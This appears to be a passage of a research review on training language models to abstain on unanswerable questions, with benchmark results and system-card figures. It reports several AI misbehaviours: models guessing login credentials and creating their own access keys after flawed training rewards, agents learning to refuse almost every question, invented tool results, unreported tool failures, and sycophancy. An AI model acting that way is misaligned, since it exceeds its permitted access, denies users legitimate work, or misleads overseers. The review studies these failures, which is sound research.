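If a model's hidden states already distinguish some unanswerable questions, modest training might be enough to change its responses. Researchers have tested this by choosing the training data or the reward themselves, which gives better evidence of cause than comparing released models. Almost all of these experiments raised abstention on at least some kinds of question. It is harder to find out how many answerable questions the trained models also refuse, and several studies did not measure this.

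### Rebutting false premises

*Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) started with trick questions, such as whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. GPT-3 answered yes, but when asked directly whether tigers lay eggs, it correctly answered no. From a handful of such cases, the researchers suspected that models often have the knowledge to reject a false premise but fail to use it because such questions are rare in ordinary text.

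Twenty annotators wrote FalseQA, a set of 2,365 questions with false premises. They also edited each question as little as possible to make it answerable. For example, a request to name software developed by Edison became a request to name software developed by Bill Gates. The researchers fine-tuned models to label each question "tricky" or "true", then explain what was wrong with the tricky ones and answer the true ones.

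Before training, MACAW 11B, a question-answering model, rebutted about 9% of false premises. After training on 256 pairs of questions it caught 81%, and after training on all 1,187 training pairs it caught 89%. But this last version also labelled 13% of ordinary questions as tricky, and its answers to ordinary questions became much worse. Mixing some ordinary questions into the training reduced these false alarms to 1.4%, while the model still caught 86% of false premises.

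The 1.4% figure makes this remedy look better than it is. The published recall and precision imply that the same model still objected to about 12% of the edited partner questions. These are a harder test because they differ from the false-premise questions by only a few words. A model can avoid most false alarms on ordinary questions just by recognizing that they don't look like trick questions. The annotators also wrote premises that were obviously false, so the experiment doesn't show that models can learn to reject false premises that take specialist knowledge to spot.

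Brahman and colleagues (2024), who created the CoCoNot questions in Tulu 3's training data, used SFT on synthetic examples covering a broader range of requests. *Abstain-R1* argues that gains from this kind of training often don't generalise beyond the curated data.

### Training on what a model doesn't know

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, instead used questions that all had answers and taught the model to abstain on the ones it got wrong. They compared the model's answer to each training question with the answer key. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. In a variant, the statement of uncertainty replaced the answer.

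The R-Tuning version of LLaMA 13B refused 96% of FalseQA's false-premise questions, 98% of questions about invented concepts and 97% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions. The base model refused 24%, 5% and 28%, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered those rates to 6%, 2% and 12%. Ordinary fine-tuning also reduced refusals for a 3-billion-parameter model, but it increased them on all three sets for LLaMA 7B.

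Refusal rates this close to 100% could mean that the model had learned to be unsure about anything unusual. FalseQA's answerable partner questions would have been a good test of this, but Zhang and colleagues reported refusal rates only for unanswerable questions. R-Tuning was much less consistent in a later test by *TIAR* (2026), where a version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained with it abstained on 96% of questions with unknown answers, 61% of those with missing context and 46% of those with false premises. The model and questions were different, but the results suggest that the near-perfect scores on FalseQA don't hold for false premises in general.

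Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, measured both kinds of error. They sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions from Llama 2 13B Chat. In the simplest version, they replaced the training answer with "I'm not able to answer" whenever all ten samples were wrong. Another version also added a phrase to the remaining answers stating how confident the model should be. A third made each sample a separate training example, so a question the model got right nine times out of ten produced nine answers and one refusal.

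| Method | Declines questions it can't answer | Declines questions it used to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct answers only | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt that permits "I don't know" | 34% | 13% |
| Refusals where all ten samples were wrong | 48% | 10% |
| The same, with stated confidence in words | 59% | 11% |
| One training example per sample | 68% | 16% |

Training on the model's own errors worked better than prompting. The version with stated confidence declined more of the questions it couldn't answer and slightly fewer of those it could. It declined 80% of questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the model could not have known about, and only 4% of very familiar questions. On ordinary search-engine questions, it declined 51% of those it couldn't answer and 14% of those it could. As with FalseQA, false refusals were rare when the answerable questions were easy to tell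 apart from the unanswerable ones.

When Becker and colleagues removed unfamiliar facts from ordinary instruction data, the edited examples may also have contained more refusals. Another of their experiments controlled for this by using the same 302 refusals and 1,777 answers in every training set and varying only the share of known facts in the answers. When asked for 500 biographies, the model refused 214 times if all the facts in its training answers were known, 13 times if half were, and 4 times if none were.

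The refusals in the training data therefore had little effect unless the other answers were limited to facts the model had already learned, which fits Kang and colleagues' result for randomly placed "I don't know" labels. If the training data contains confident answers about unfamiliar subjects as well as refusals, the model can't learn to use unfamiliarity as a cue for refusing.

### Penalties for refusing answerable questions

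*Abstain-R1* trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 4,600 examples based on AbstentionBench. The examples covered mathematics, medicine, reading comprehension and other subjects, but excluded deliberately vague questions. The second stage was reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable, with extra reward for correctly saying what was missing. The paper also varied the penalty for saying "I don't know" to an answerable problem and tested several simpler methods.

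| Version | Abstains on unanswerable questions | False refusals | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9% | 19% | 49% |
| Five examples in the prompt, no training | 59% | 23% | 50% |
| SFT only | 52% | 17% | 55% |
| SFT on a larger set | 78% | 24% | 47% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65% | 13% | 53% |
| Both stages, no penalty | 82% | 36% | 46% |
| Both stages, penalty of 0.5 | 64% | 23% | 57% |
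| Both stages, penalty of 1 | 68% | 20% | 57% |
| Both stages, no unanswerable questions | 4% | 0.5% | 68% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 lowered false refusals by 16 percentage points and abstention on unanswerable questions by 14. The gap between the two rates hardly changed, going from 46 points to 48. So the penalty made the model more willing to answer in general, with little sign that the model became better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A penalty of 0.5 gave worse results than a penalty of 1 on both measures, possibly because of chance differences between training runs.

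The original model refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones, so it is a weak baseline. Putting five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, produced most of the rise in abstention without any training. Training made more difference to the explanations. The prompted model correctly identified what was missing in 44% of the unanswerable questions, and the fully trained model did so in 55%. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone abstained often but identified what was missing in only 9%, probably because it produced too few correct explanations at the start for the reward to reinforce.

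Changing the reward can have a much more dramatic effect if a model can't tell which questions it will get right. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two models on multiple-choice medical questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored −1, and "I don't know" scored r, which they varied. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of 2p − 1, so abstaining is better when

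p < (1 + r)/2

| r | Abstaining is better below | Granite 2B abstains | Qwen3 4B abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The original questions have four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time, and at r = −0.5 abstaining never has a higher expected reward than guessing. Granite answered about 47% correctly before training. If its confidence were the same on every question, its best policy would switch from always answering to always abstaining between r = −0.25 and r = 0, and its behavior came close to that. Qwen3 changed more gradually. Each figure comes from about 100 test questions, so small differences mean little. Every question had an answer, so the experiment measures the downside of caution but not its benefit on unanswerable questions.

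The share of unanswerable questions in the training data can cause a similar jump. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained models on questions about facts tied to particular dates, each with a passage. For example, a question about who was married to Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967 has no answer because she had divorced in 1965. A model trained with reinforcement learning rarely abstained when 12.4% of its training questions were unanswerable, but always abstained when 50% were.

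The reward could explain this. Correctly answering "No Answer" earned 1 point, and an exact answer to an answerable question earned 2. If a share u of the questions are unanswerable, and a model that can't tell which ones gets a share p of the rest right, then, ignoring partial credit, it would average 2p(1 − u) points per question by always answering and u by always abstaining. At u = 0.124, always answering is better if p is above about 7%, but at u = 0.5, p has to be above 50%.

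Search agents, which look up information before answering, can also learn to refuse almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a reward of 0.05 for refusing led an agent trained with reinforcement learning from scratch to refuse 99.9% of the time. An agent that rarely finds the right answer early in training would earn more from a small guaranteed reward than from trying to answer, so it might stop trying before it improved. When the agent had some supervised training first, larger refusal rewards improved precision but lowered accuracy.

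### Effects on other abilities

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that cautious refusal is easy to teach and doesn't harm performance on other tasks. Their training mixed trivia, longer factual answers and mathematics problems, a quarter of which were unanswerable. For short questions, a correct response scored 1, a wrong answer scored 0, and an "I don't know" to an answerable question scored 0.1.

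In the version of Qwen3-4B whose training also checked a summary of its reasoning, refusals rose from 54% to 97% on SelfAware's unanswerable questions and from 6% to 74% on unanswerable mathematics. Wrong answers to trivia fell from 66% to 29%, while correct answers rose from 34% to 45%. The gain in correct answers is good evidence that the extra caution did little harm on trivia. During training of the other model, MiMo-7B, wrong answers fell quickly at first, and correct answers rose noticeably only later.

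But the claim that other tasks didn't suffer is too strong. Qwen3-4B's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 50% to 47.5%. In a version trained without checking the reasoning, it fell to 43%, and the 2024 score fell from 62.5% to 55%. Wang and colleagues suggest that their mathematics data was of lower quality than the data Qwen's developers had used, which would mean that the data caused the loss, not learning to refuse. MiMo-7B improved on both competitions. Long answers also became shorter, and Qwen3-4B's biographies contained about half as many factual claims. Wang and colleagues tested only unanswerable questions from SelfAware and the mathematics set, so they did not measure false refusals on either.

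The refusals also depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, only half the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. They recommend including the instruction in the system prompt.

### Transfer to other kinds of question

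The table compares results across training methods. The starting figures are for the model before this training, except in the "known facts" rows, where they are for a model trained with ordinary SFT. Becker and colleagues' test sets contain equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so their false-refusal rates can be calculated from the published recall and precision.

| Training | Test questions | Abstention | False refusals |
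|---|---|---|---|
| False premises plus ordinary questions (MACAW 11B) | New false premises | 9% → 86% | 12% on edited partner questions |
| R-Tuning (LLaMA 13B) | False premises | 24% → 96% | Not reported |
| R-Tuning (LLaMA 13B) | Invented concepts | 5% → 98% | Not reported |
| Trivia with stated confidence (Llama 2 13B Chat) | Papers from 2023 | 0% → 80% | 4% on familiar questions |
| Answers limited to known facts (Qwen3 4B) | False premises | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
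| Answers limited to known facts (Qwen3 4B) | Invented concepts | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| Answers limited to known facts (Qwen3 4B) | Real questions with a noun replaced by an invented one | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |
| Abstain-R1 (3B) | Kinds used in training | 9% → 68% | 19% → 20% |
| Abstain-R1 (3B) | Abstain-QA, an unseen benchmark | 30% → 40% | 15% → 17% |
| Rewards for refusing mathematics and trivia (Qwen3-4B) | SelfAware | 54% → 97% | Not reported |

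Training on one kind of unanswerable question often raises abstention on others, but the model doesn't necessarily get better at recognizing them. In Becker and colleagues' results, abstention on invented concepts rose by 22 points and false refusals by 15, so the model became somewhat better at distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones. On false premises, abstention rose by less than 8 points and false refusals by 11. Accuracy in deciding whether to refuse fell from 72.6% to 70.8%, although the F1 score rose slightly, from 67.4 to 68.7.

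This pattern suggests that the model mainly learned to abstain on unfamiliar subjects, which fits the evidence from hidden states.

Although Abstain-R1 gained much less on Abstain-QA than on its own test, its false refusals barely rose, so the gain is a modest but real sign of transfer. The larger gains from R-Tuning and Wang and colleagues' training are harder to interpret without matching figures for answerable questions.

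Zhou and colleagues found that the training can also transfer badly. They took their models trained on dated facts and tested them on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. SFT on the easier dated questions raised Qwen2.5-7B's abstention on unanswerable reading questions from 13% to 69%, but the precision of its abstentions fell from 91% to 76%. Reinforcement learning on the same questions cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's abstention from 83% to under 1%. Before this training, the small model had also refused over a thousand answerable questions, so its 83% partly reflected indiscriminate refusal. Since most of the training questions had answers and those answers earned more reward, the trained model may have learned to answer by default whenever a question looked different from its training data.

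### What preference training adds to SFT

There is little controlled evidence on whether preference training improves abstention more than SFT can. Becker and colleagues tested the released OLMo 3 7B checkpoints on biographies of 500 people. The model refused 9 times after SFT, 200 times after DPO and 229 times after RLVR. The share of its claims that were correct rose from 31% after SFT to 46% after DPO, and the number of correct claims also rose, so DPO did more than make the model refuse. Moon also found that OLMo 3 abstained more on trivia after preference training. But the training stages used different data, so more SFT on suitable examples might have had the same effect.

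Preference training can use bad responses as well as good ones, which helped when Franzone and colleagues trained models to judge responses. No result here shows the same advantage for an assistant answering unanswerable questions.

Comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning with automatic rewards are more common, and they don't consistently favor either. Schulman expected imitation to teach a model how to abstain and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. Jha and colleagues' results on open-ended mathematics problems partly support this. Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so reinforcement learning alone had almost no abstentions to reward, and the abstention rate stayed at 0%. When the model first went through SFT with "I don't know" as the answer to a random 30% of questions, it abstained 39% of the time after reinforcement learning.

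However, *Abstain-R1* found that SFT without reinforcement learning could also teach a model when to abstain. SFT on the larger set produced a gap of 54 points between correct abstentions and false refusals, compared with 48 points for the full two-stage method, which includes reinforcement learning. But the larger set included reasoning written by a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, and accuracy on answerable questions was 10 points lower than with the two-stage method.

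For questions that have answers, it may be more effective to leave the model unchanged and train a separate component to decide which of its answers to give. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B. The reinforcement learning methods they tried gave no consistent gains. With a filter based on the original model's confidence, the system answered 20% of trivia questions and got 23% of those wrong. With a trained answer selector, it answered 31% and got 14.5% of those wrong, which means many more correct answers and about the same number of wrong ones. The selector must have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a change in willingness to answer would not normally have this effect.

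## How current deployed assistants respond

Most of these experiments used models small enough for a university laboratory to train, and the commercial assistants Kirichenko and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are several generations old. Evidence about the assistants people use in late 2026 comes mainly from a few outside studies and from system cards, the reports developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Newer assistants are much better at admitting that a tool is missing, but they still give unsupported answers when a prompt offers a list of wrong options or when it takes some work to see that no answer follows.

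### Results from system cards

The most relevant results come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to that card, gives the figures.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Honest response to a false premise | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| Nothing invented when the model lacks the tool it needs | 26.0% | 84.8% |
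| Nothing invented when an attachment is missing or a placeholder is unfilled | – | 93.8% |
| Correct answers on SimpleQA Verified, where every question has an answer | about 46% | 70.2% |

Earlier models often wrote a fake database query and fake results. Mythos Preview instead told the user that it had no such tool and suggested an alternative. However, Opus 4.6 did worse on this test than the older Opus 4.5, which scored 35.1%.

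The small gain on false premises is more surprising, because Mythos Preview recalled far more facts than Opus 4.6. So missing knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the remaining failures. The first three rows also don't measure false refusals.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, followed in September. These versions immediately precede the current ones, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes. The card's honesty section has no false-premise test. In about 4,100 sessions where another model probed its behavior, Mythos 5.1 misreported the contents of files, tool outputs and earlier messages significantly less than previous Claude models.

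Mythos 5.1 also answers factual questions from memory more often than Mythos 5. AA-Omniscience tests this on 41 topics without web search. Its net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, with abstentions counted as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. It abstained less and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. The two increases must have been about equal, since the net score hardly changed. These questions all have answers, so the result doesn't show how the model responds to unanswerable ones.

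Anthropic's researchers also compared what the model represented internally with what it wrote, using a tool that translates hidden states into text. They looked mostly at transcripts from an early version that monitoring had flagged. In some, the model invented something and apparently represented it as invented. In others, it left out a caveat that it seemed to treat as important. Anthropic doesn't report how often either happened. Both resemble the cases where reasoning models identified missing information but answered anyway.

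OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. The test measures how often the model's final message fails to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, omitted it ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI left out the instructions against deceptive behavior that its apps normally give the model, so the improvement comes from the model itself.

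OpenAI also reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors, and The Next Web (2026) reports that its hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. The system card measures errors on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a mistake. Because these conversations were selected for earlier models' mistakes, a new model that makes different mistakes would look somewhat better on them even if it were no more accurate overall.

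Google has published less than OpenAI and Anthropic. Werth, in *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns*, criticizes the company for withholding hallucination rates that the other two release. Google DeepMind (2025) does report that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model abstained or guessed on the questions it didn't answer correctly.

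### Login screens without a password

Anthropic's September card gives a possible training cause for a finding about tasks with missing information. During reinforcement learning on computer use, a small fraction of tasks opened on a login screen but gave the model no username or password. Some of these environments rewarded the model for getting past the screen, which encouraged it to try common combinations such as "admin" and "admin123". In more extreme cases, it created new access keys for itself.

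Anthropic then tested its models on login screens in environments that did not have this flaw during training. Every production Claude model tried to guess the credentials in every task. In about 20% of attempts, Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways to get past the login screen.

The earlier argument about checking only final results predicts this. But Anthropic reports no results for a version of the model trained without the faulty tasks, so it is unclear how much of the habit those tasks caused. All the models may have guessed for a more general reason, such as training that rewards finishing tasks. After an audit, Anthropic temporarily removed about half of its computer-use environments from future training because they rewarded such workarounds or left room for them.

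### Published rules on uncertainty and clarification

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and OpenAI trains Astra on many examples that apply it to real situations. The first version, from May 2024, ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. When a question has no valid answer, the first two are impossible, so giving no answer ranks highest. That version also says the assistant should ask a clarifying question when a request in a live conversation is markedly unclear, but should normally just respond when the request comes from a program.

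OpenAI's launch post for Astra describes a similar balance. The model fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the reply could change the outcome. If the user doesn't respond, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits before making consequential decisions. Many abstention benchmarks would count some of this intended behavior as failure, because they require the model to stop whenever a detail is missing.

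Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document it calls a constitution, under which Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant and ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. A Google spokesperson described a less specific goal to Mashable: "objective, direct responses that avoid flattery". A direct response to the question about Orwell and "Tom Sawyer" could be an invented date or a blunt correction, and this goal doesn't determine which one the assistant should give.

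None of these rules requires a model to always answer. If training does make these assistants answer unanswerable questions, the cause is more likely a mismatch between the written rules and what the training rewards, as with the login screens.

### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

The best-known case of user approval changing a deployed assistant is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said that May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The results of its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt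 that the model's behavior was slightly off.

OpenAI's account of the update is good evidence that user ratings can make a model more likely to agree with users, and that ordinary tests can miss the change. It provides very little evidence about unanswerable questions, because OpenAI changed several things at once and the account gives no abstention rates before and after the update.

Preference training could plausibly make assistants better or worse at handling false premises. A user who believes Orwell wrote "Tom Sawyer" might give a thumbs-up to an invented date, but another might be glad of the correction. Tulu 3 became more agreeable during post-training but also got better at handling false premises.

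### Multiple-choice questions with the right answer removed

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) deleted the correct option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions and let models either pick one of the remaining options or reply "ABSTAIN". This in effect gave each question the false premise that one of the listed options was right. In the prompt, they told the models to abstain if no option was valid, and that a correct choice scored 4 points, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining scored 0.

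The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly in every run before the deletion.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Abstains after deletion | Picks a wrong option despite having solved the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 85.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 79.3% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.2% | 90.1% | 9.1% |
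| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 69.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 47.8% | 45.5% |

The last column is the most informative because it mostly rules out ignorance as an explanation. Claude Sonnet 5 could reliably solve these problems, but it chose a wrong option on about a fifth of them after the correct one was removed. Some of these choices may be defensible, since a few remaining options could be equivalent to the deleted answer even after filtering. The original questions required a choice, so there is no matching false-refusal rate.

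Changing the penalty had almost no effect. When the penalty was half a point, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option on 13.1% of the questions it had solved, compared with 13.2% when the penalty was 2 points. The model may still have taken the penalty into account. If a wrong choice loses x points, choosing is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above x/(4 + x), which is 11% for the smaller penalty and 33% for the larger. A model that was confident in a wrong option would therefore choose it under either penalty.

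Telling models that there might be no valid option helped much more. Of the questions it had solved, Gemini 3 Flash picked a wrong option on 31.2% when the prompt stated only the scoring and on 9.1% when the prompt also included this warning. Moon found the same pattern in small models.

Models also did worse outside mathematics. On 340 questions from a range of subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option on 42.2% of those it had previously answered correctly every time. Kim and Jung caution against a direct comparison because the two sets differ in size and number of options. One plausible reason is that a model can calculate an answer in mathematics and see that it isn't listed, while in other subjects it often has to judge whether the closest option is good enough.

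### Preferences that don't determine an answer

The missing information is harder to notice in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026). The study gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B lists of preferences and asked questions that the lists did not always answer.

Suppose someone ranks an apple above a banana, a banana above a cherry and a cherry above a date. This doesn't tell us whether they would rather have the apple and the date or the banana and the cherry. On such questions, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the best item, even when that bundle contained one item and the alternative contained 20. Most of their answers did not identify this rule as an assumption.

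Models were far less accurate on undetermined questions than on matched questions that had an answer, and their accuracy was close to zero in several settings. The gap was smallest when a model only had to notice that an item was missing from a list, and largest when it had to work out that no answer followed from information that looked complete. Hosseini and colleagues counted a definite answer as wrong even if the model stated its assumption, but accepting those answers made almost no difference to the gap.

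When some items had no stated order, Claude and Gemini tended to commit to an answer anyway. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often stopped searching too early and answered that the items could not be compared, so they did well on undetermined questions but poorly on questions where a chain of comparisons gave an answer. A test with only undetermined questions would have made these two look like the better models.

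Adding an option such as "there is not enough information to decide" had mixed effects. On the questions about unordered items, it helped Gemini detect undetermined cases but led Claude to choose that option even when there was an answer. In another set of tasks, the models had to pair people up under certain conditions, which was sometimes impossible. When the prompt allowed them to report that no solution existed, they caught more of the impossible cases but also wrongly rejected possible ones.

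In a version where the models only had to choose among proposed solutions, they rarely picked "none of the above", even when every option was invalid. The models in Kim and Jung's study rejected most lists that had no valid option. Much of this difference is probably due to how hard the options were to check, because Kim and Jung's models could usually solve the mathematics problems themselves.

### Heavy penalties on answerable questions

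In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 frontier models on grade-school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. The prompt stated that a correct answer would earn 1 point, abstaining would earn 0, and an error would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of answers wrong. With a 10% error rate and a 100-point penalty, a model that answered everything would average −9.1 points per question.

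Mohamadi and colleagues show that stating a penalty for wrong answers often fails, but their conclusion that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none is too broad. Kim and Jung reduced wrong choices by telling models when to abstain, and the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded to stated thresholds. A model that is nearly certain of every answer would also keep answering even if it applied the scoring rule, and the cause would then be its overconfidence.

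Putting the penalty into the training reward did reduce errors. On competition mathematics, Qwen3.5-4B answered 11.4% of problems wrong when trained with no penalty for errors, and 2.75% when trained with a penalty of 10. But the model trained with the penalty also abstained on 34% of the problems, and correct answers fell from about 89% to 63%, a loss of roughly three correct answers for every wrong one avoided.

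### Why deployed assistants can't isolate a training stage

A change between two commercial models rarely has a single identifiable cause. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. Anthropic says paid workers help by choosing between responses, but its general description of training doesn't include the number of unanswerable prompts they saw or the instructions they followed. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists their training data and methods as undisclosed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports no meaningful change in the training summary for the newest models.

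The instructions that a developer or business adds to each conversation can change a model's behavior as much as another round of training. In OpenAI's tests of workplace tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases, 18.8% of the time. Written instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation lowered the rate to 8.0% with no change to the weights. Instructions can also make a model less truthful. When a system prompt steered Mythos 5.1 toward false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked, it sometimes agreed with them even though its reasoning identified them as false.

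When safeguards block Fable 5.1 from continuing, a less capable Claude model can take over, so the user may not be talking to the model they selected. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers found the earlier Fable 5 sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 partway through a task, and that the switch appeared in a separate log, not in the response. An abstention rate calculated from the responses alone could therefore combine results from two models with different training.

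Search tools change which questions are answerable. An assistant with web access can answer a question about last week's election that it could not answer from memory. It may also find a page that corrects a false premise, which would look like better abstention even if training had changed nothing. AA-Omniscience avoids this problem by giving models no search access, but its scores are for a more limited system than the one most people use.
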